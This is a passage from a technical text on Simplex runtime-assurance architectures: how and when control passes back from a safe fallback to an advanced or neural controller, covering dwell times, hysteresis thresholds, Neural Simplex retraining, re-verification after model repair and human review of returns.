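Even if returning control is safe, the system should not switch back and forth rapidly, because two controllers that are each stable can make a machine unstable if they alternate too quickly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) therefore add a waiting time in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. Their advanced controller regains control only if its next action would keep the robot in the safe region and at least a time T_d has passed since the switch.

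Designers can also set separate thresholds for entering and leaving the fallback. Suppose a car enters a cautious mode when its estimate of the available braking falls below 5 m/s². With a single threshold, an estimate that fluctuates between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s² would make the car switch modes repeatedly. If the car returns to normal only above 5.5 m/s², it stays in cautious mode during these fluctuations. If the estimate can change by at most 0.1 m/s² per second, at least 5 s must pass between switches. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves a general result of this kind.

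In their later design, Jäger and colleagues required the robot to be well inside a region where switching cannot destabilise it, instead of waiting a fixed time. They tried return thresholds at 80, 90 and 100 percent of the region's limit and found no systematic difference. Their robot's safe region extended well beyond the return region, so even the loosest threshold left a margin.

Both methods prevent rapid switching, but neither provides evidence that the model is correct. After an invalidation alarm, the return region may also be wrong, because designers calculated it from the same model.

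### Neural Simplex: retraining before return

If the advanced controller caused the switch, it may make the same mistake again when it regains control. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, address this by retraining it in the meantime. Their advanced controller is a neural network, and the system works as follows:

1. If the network proposes an action that would take the machine out of the recoverable region, the baseline controller takes over.
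2. The network continues to propose actions, but they no longer reach the machine. A program simulates one step of each and penalises those that would leave the region.
3. The network learns from these results while the baseline controller is in charge.
4. The network regains control when the return condition holds.

Phan and colleagues use two conditions for returning control to the network. One is that a simulation of the network's control over a fixed number of steps shows no new switch. The other is that the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

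They tested the second condition on a simulated rover that must reach a target among obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 m/s and it brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it can stop within 0.2 m. When the rover is at full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring it within 0.41 m of an obstacle. The network regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover can travel in five control steps.

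In 10,000 runs, the baseline controller took over in 456, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. The network was then tested without a fallback from 1,000 starting positions. Retraining reduced the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action from 100 to 8, and increased the number in which it reached the target from 865 to 970. Another 3 million samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. However, the obstacles were the same in training and testing, and the network still needed a fallback because it failed in those 8 runs.

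The other experiment tested insulin control for a simulated diabetes patient. The baseline controller could only switch off the pump, because nothing can remove insulin already given. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates.

These results depend on the simulator that supplies the retraining data. If the example car is on a slippery road but its simulator assumes braking at 6 m/s², retraining would teach the network to rely on grip that does not exist. The network would then pass the return condition because the simulation used to check it makes the same assumption. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real machine to future work.

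### Proving safety again after a repair

When engineers repair the world model, they first need to test it on data that they did not use for the repair. If a car brakes at 3 m/s² in a wet-road test and they change the model to match, that test will agree with the new model. To claim that the brakes deliver at least 3 m/s² on 99 percent of wet roads, they would need about 300 stops on a representative sample of wet roads, none of them below 3 m/s². Waymo's cars returned to freeways in summer 2026 after a software repair, and entered closed lanes again that October.

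They also need a new proof. If only a number has changed, they may be able to substitute it into a symbolic proof such as CESAR's. If the form of the equations has changed, they have to repeat the analysis. Jäger and colleagues needed about 100 minutes on a laptop to verify one configuration of their baseline controller, and they compared 24 configurations.

The proof must include the fallback. With brakes that deliver 3 m/s², the example car's baseline controller has to take over at 80.1 m. If engineers correct the advanced controller's model but keep the old switching distance of 46.1 m, a car at 20 m/s could still hit the obstacle at 13.5 m/s. Engineers should also check the fallback against the rest of the current system, as Knight Capital's old code shows.

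Finally, engineers have to restart the monitor. The money that the betting monitor won against the old model is not evidence against the new one, so the monitor should start again with one unit. It should bet only on new observations, because engineers chose the repaired model to fit the old ones. Each restart also adds another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 5 percent each time, ten independent restarts have about a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Designers can keep the total below 5 percent by allowing 2.5 percent for the first restart, 1.25 percent for the second and so on, but the monitor then takes longer to detect a wrong model.

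Some fallbacks update their model while the machine is running. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) describes one that recalculates its model and control rule from the latest sensor data each time it takes over, and returns control when the machine is back in an inner safe region. On simulated rough terrain with unexpected ice, a four-legged robot with this system reached all four waypoints. The robot hit an obstacle when it used Neural Simplex, and fell when it used a conventional runtime assurance system. The comparison gives only one outcome for each design, so it does not show how reliable they are. The safety proof still requires accurate sensors and a limit on the remaining model error. Another mechanism checks whether the error is within that limit and tries to compensate if it is not.

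### Automatic or human return

In the original Simplex architecture, according to Phan and colleagues, the advanced controller stayed disabled until a person re-enabled it. Automatic return is more practical when the controller made a mistake but the world model still fits. Without it, someone would have had to approve the return to the advanced controller in all 456 runs in which the rover switched to its fallback.

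The case for a human decision is stronger after an invalidation alarm, because a person can investigate causes that the model does not represent, and engineers may have to repair the model anyway. But the person needs evidence that does not come from the failed component. Two of the crews whose flights the BEA compared with Air France flight 447 re-engaged the autopilot while two incorrect airspeed readings agreed with each other.

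A designer can combine automatic returns from the fallback with human review by limiting the number of automatic returns. Suppose an undetected model error gives each return a 2 percent chance of ending in an accident. The chance of at least one accident would be about 64 percent over fifty returns and 6 percent over three. After the third return, the next alarm should put the machine in its fallback until someone has found out why the alarm keeps recurring, if it can stay there safely.
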